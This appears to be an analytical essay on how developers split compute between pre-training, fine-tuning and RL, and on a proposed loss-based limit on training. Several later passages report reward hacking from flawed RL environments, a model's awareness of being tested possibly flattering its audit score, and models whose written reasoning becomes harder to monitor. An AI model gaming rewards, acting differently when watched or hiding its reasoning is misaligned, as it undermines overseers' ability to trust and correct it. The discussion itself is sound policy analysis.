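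When a classifier must get six decisions right to earn a reward, one that guesses at random earns it 1.6% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time on each decision earns it 53% of the time. RL therefore starts slowly, and some fine-tuning beforehand shortens this slow phase. Patel and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights on grade-school mathematics. Without fine-tuning, its reward stayed near zero at first.

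Optimising all three stages together gave pre-training the largest share. RL's share fell at large budgets, partly because longer fine-tuning improved both RL's early progress and the level it eventually reached. The frozen directions probably contributed too, because neither fine-tuning nor RL can recover information that pre-training missed. Once the classifier makes good use of the directions it has, more RL can't add much, and halving the lowest achievable error takes about four times as much pre-training data.

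The chess experiments left out both effects. The researchers used a fixed fine-tuning recipe, so they split the budget only between pre-training and RL, and their law has no ceiling set by the base model. RL also trained the network itself instead of a classifier on top of frozen features. The reward doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies gave credit only for a completely correct sequence. The chess runs may cover the rising part of a curve that would later turn down. Neither study shows where a frontier developer would be on such a curve, and the second result comes from single-layer networks, which are too simple for their percentages to guide a real budget.

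The second study suggests why the best RL share may differ between companies. The best share rose when more of the corrections used in fine-tuning were wrong, and when the corrections were perfect, it was better to use fine-tuning alone. A company that can copy good solutions from a stronger model has close to perfect corrections and may need relatively little RL. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy from, so it has more reason to spend heavily on RL.

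### Dividing the RL budget itself

The same rule applies within RL, where a developer has to choose between generating rollouts, training on them and judging them. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the budget into these parts:

total RL compute = generating rollouts + updating the model + scoring rollouts

Wilhelm and Kao ran GRPO with LoRA on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared runs with about the same total FLOP. For the 3-billion-parameter model with automatic checks, the run with the highest training reward used about 72% of its compute for updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning steps, the best share for updates fell to about 44%. They caution that this drop doesn't mean the model needed less learning, because the scoring model was larger than the model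 being trained and used a noticeable part of the compute budget.

The best division also depended on the measure of success. Runs with the most updates usually had the highest accuracy on new problems, while a judge of reasoning quality gave its highest scores to runs with a moderate number. But the accuracy differences were small. The best runs for the five kinds of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 problems, where chance produces an error of about 2 points. The model also wrote only two rollouts per problem, while larger projects use 16 or more.

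The 72% figure is unlikely to suit agents. If generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, updates take 75% of the FLOP when a model trains once on everything it writes. An agent that rereads a long context can use nearly 90% of its FLOP on generation before it makes a single update. Two developers with the same RL share may therefore get very different amounts of learning, so Wilhelm and Kao recommend publishing the breakdown as well as the total.

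### What a count of FLOP leaves out

FLOP counts cover only part of a developer's costs. Patel and colleagues note that their calculation omits the cost of obtaining good demonstrations and verifying answers. RL has a similar cost for building the tasks, software environments and checks.

Suppose every dollar of RL compute requires another dollar for building tasks. In the earlier example, RL should still get 25% of the money, but only half of that would buy compute. RL would then account for about 14% of the compute, so a developer that looked only at FLOP would conclude that it was spending too little on RL. Better tasks can also make RL more productive, which would justify giving it a larger share.

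The split should also take into account the compute needed to run the model after training. Suppose training takes 10²⁵ FLOP and the model has 100 billion active weights. If heavier RL makes each answer 1,000 tokens longer, the extra tokens in 50 billion answers will take as much compute as all of training. A widely used model should therefore get less of the kind of RL that lengthens answers than benchmark scores alone would justify. But RL can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, by training an agent to finish in fewer steps or by making a small model good enough to replace a larger one that takes more compute per token.

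Reuse works in RL's favour. Developers often train later models on the outputs of earlier RL runs, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1's reasoning into V3. Suppose that m models each have their own pre-training but all learn from one RL run, and that copying the result costs almost nothing. The best ratio of that run to each model's pre-training becomes

R / P = m · b / a

If a is 3, b is 1 and three models share one RL run, that run should be as large as the pre-training of each model. RL then takes 25% of the combined budget, but its share looks like 50% when the run is compared with only one model's pre-training. A company can also share one pre-training run among several released models. The published ratio for a single model can therefore look unbalanced even if the developer divided its whole budget well.

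### Limits based on pre-training loss

The division of compute became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that developers compare their pre-training losses and use them to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

机器之心 summarises the case for using loss, which captures broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Loss may also help developers anticipate abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and they can measure it before they begin RL, which may carry risks of its own. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki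 expects the next important change in ability at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had reached 0.732, so at the 2026 rate of improvement the company would enter that range in about two and a half months.

However, loss doesn't measure what RL adds. Caputo (2025) had already pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pre-training just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan applied the objection to Pachocki's proposal, noting that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

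Kaplan also argues that such a limit would lead developers to put more RL into smaller, cheaper base models, and might even lead them to move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose a developer has reached the limit with 75 units of pre-training and 25 of RL, and its budget then grows tenfold. The table treats the limit as a cap on pre-training compute.

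| | Pre-training | RL | RL share | Gain in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 75 | 25 | 25% | |
| After it, without a limit | 750 | 250 | 25% | 4.0 |
| After it, with a limit | 75 | 925 | 92.5% | 1.6 |

The limit slows the developer down, removing about 60% of the gain, but nearly all of the budget now goes to RL. A limit on loss would raise RL's share further, because better algorithms would let the developer reach the permitted loss with less compute. If RL reached a ceiling on the older base model, progress would slow more than the table shows.

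Whether this would be more dangerous depends on how heavy RL changes a model's behaviour. As evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. According to 机器之心, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with larger and stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan attributes this to more intelligent base models generalising better from alignment training.

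Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. More fundamentally, the four models have different base models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the amount of RL. The scores suggest that a smaller base model is a worse starting point for alignment, but they don't show that adding RL to it makes its behaviour worse, which the argument depends on. A direct test would be to train copies of the same small base model with different amounts of RL and audit each one.

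Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended result. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. More RL in the same flawed environments would plausibly make the behaviour worse. But developers can repair environments, so heavy RL is dangerous when the rewards are poor, though not necessarily otherwise.

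Stronger pre-training has risks too. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan acknowledges these problems but expects monitoring models to improve too. He considers it riskier to limit pre-training while leaving RL unrestricted.

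Developers could also easily evade a limit on loss. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and adding other training objectives, either of which could worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, but to look worse on a broad test of the finished model, a company would have to release a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable and still have an infinite loss on ordinary text. They think auditors would notice anything so crude, but may struggle to define evasion when a company has other reasons to change its tokenizer or training objective.

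Another difficulty is that developers could spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train, a concern of Anthropic's that Lorica (2026) relays in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, because a company could apply the stored-up improvements all at once when the limit ended, and others could steal them in the meantime. Allowing RL to continue reduces the overhang a little, since some progress goes into models immediately. But it also weakens the limit, because RL alone might still improve existing base models a lot.

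Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though Pachocki himself listed progress outside pre-training as one of its weaknesses. They think this weakness makes a limit on loss incomplete but not harmful, and that developers could add rules for RL later. That argument is convincing if RL would grow at much the same pace without the limit. It is weaker if the limit itself causes the shift to RL, as the marginal rule predicts, because the risk from that shift would then come before the rules for RL.

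Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures that, unlike loss, reflect the effects of RL. These include the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it to build stronger ones.
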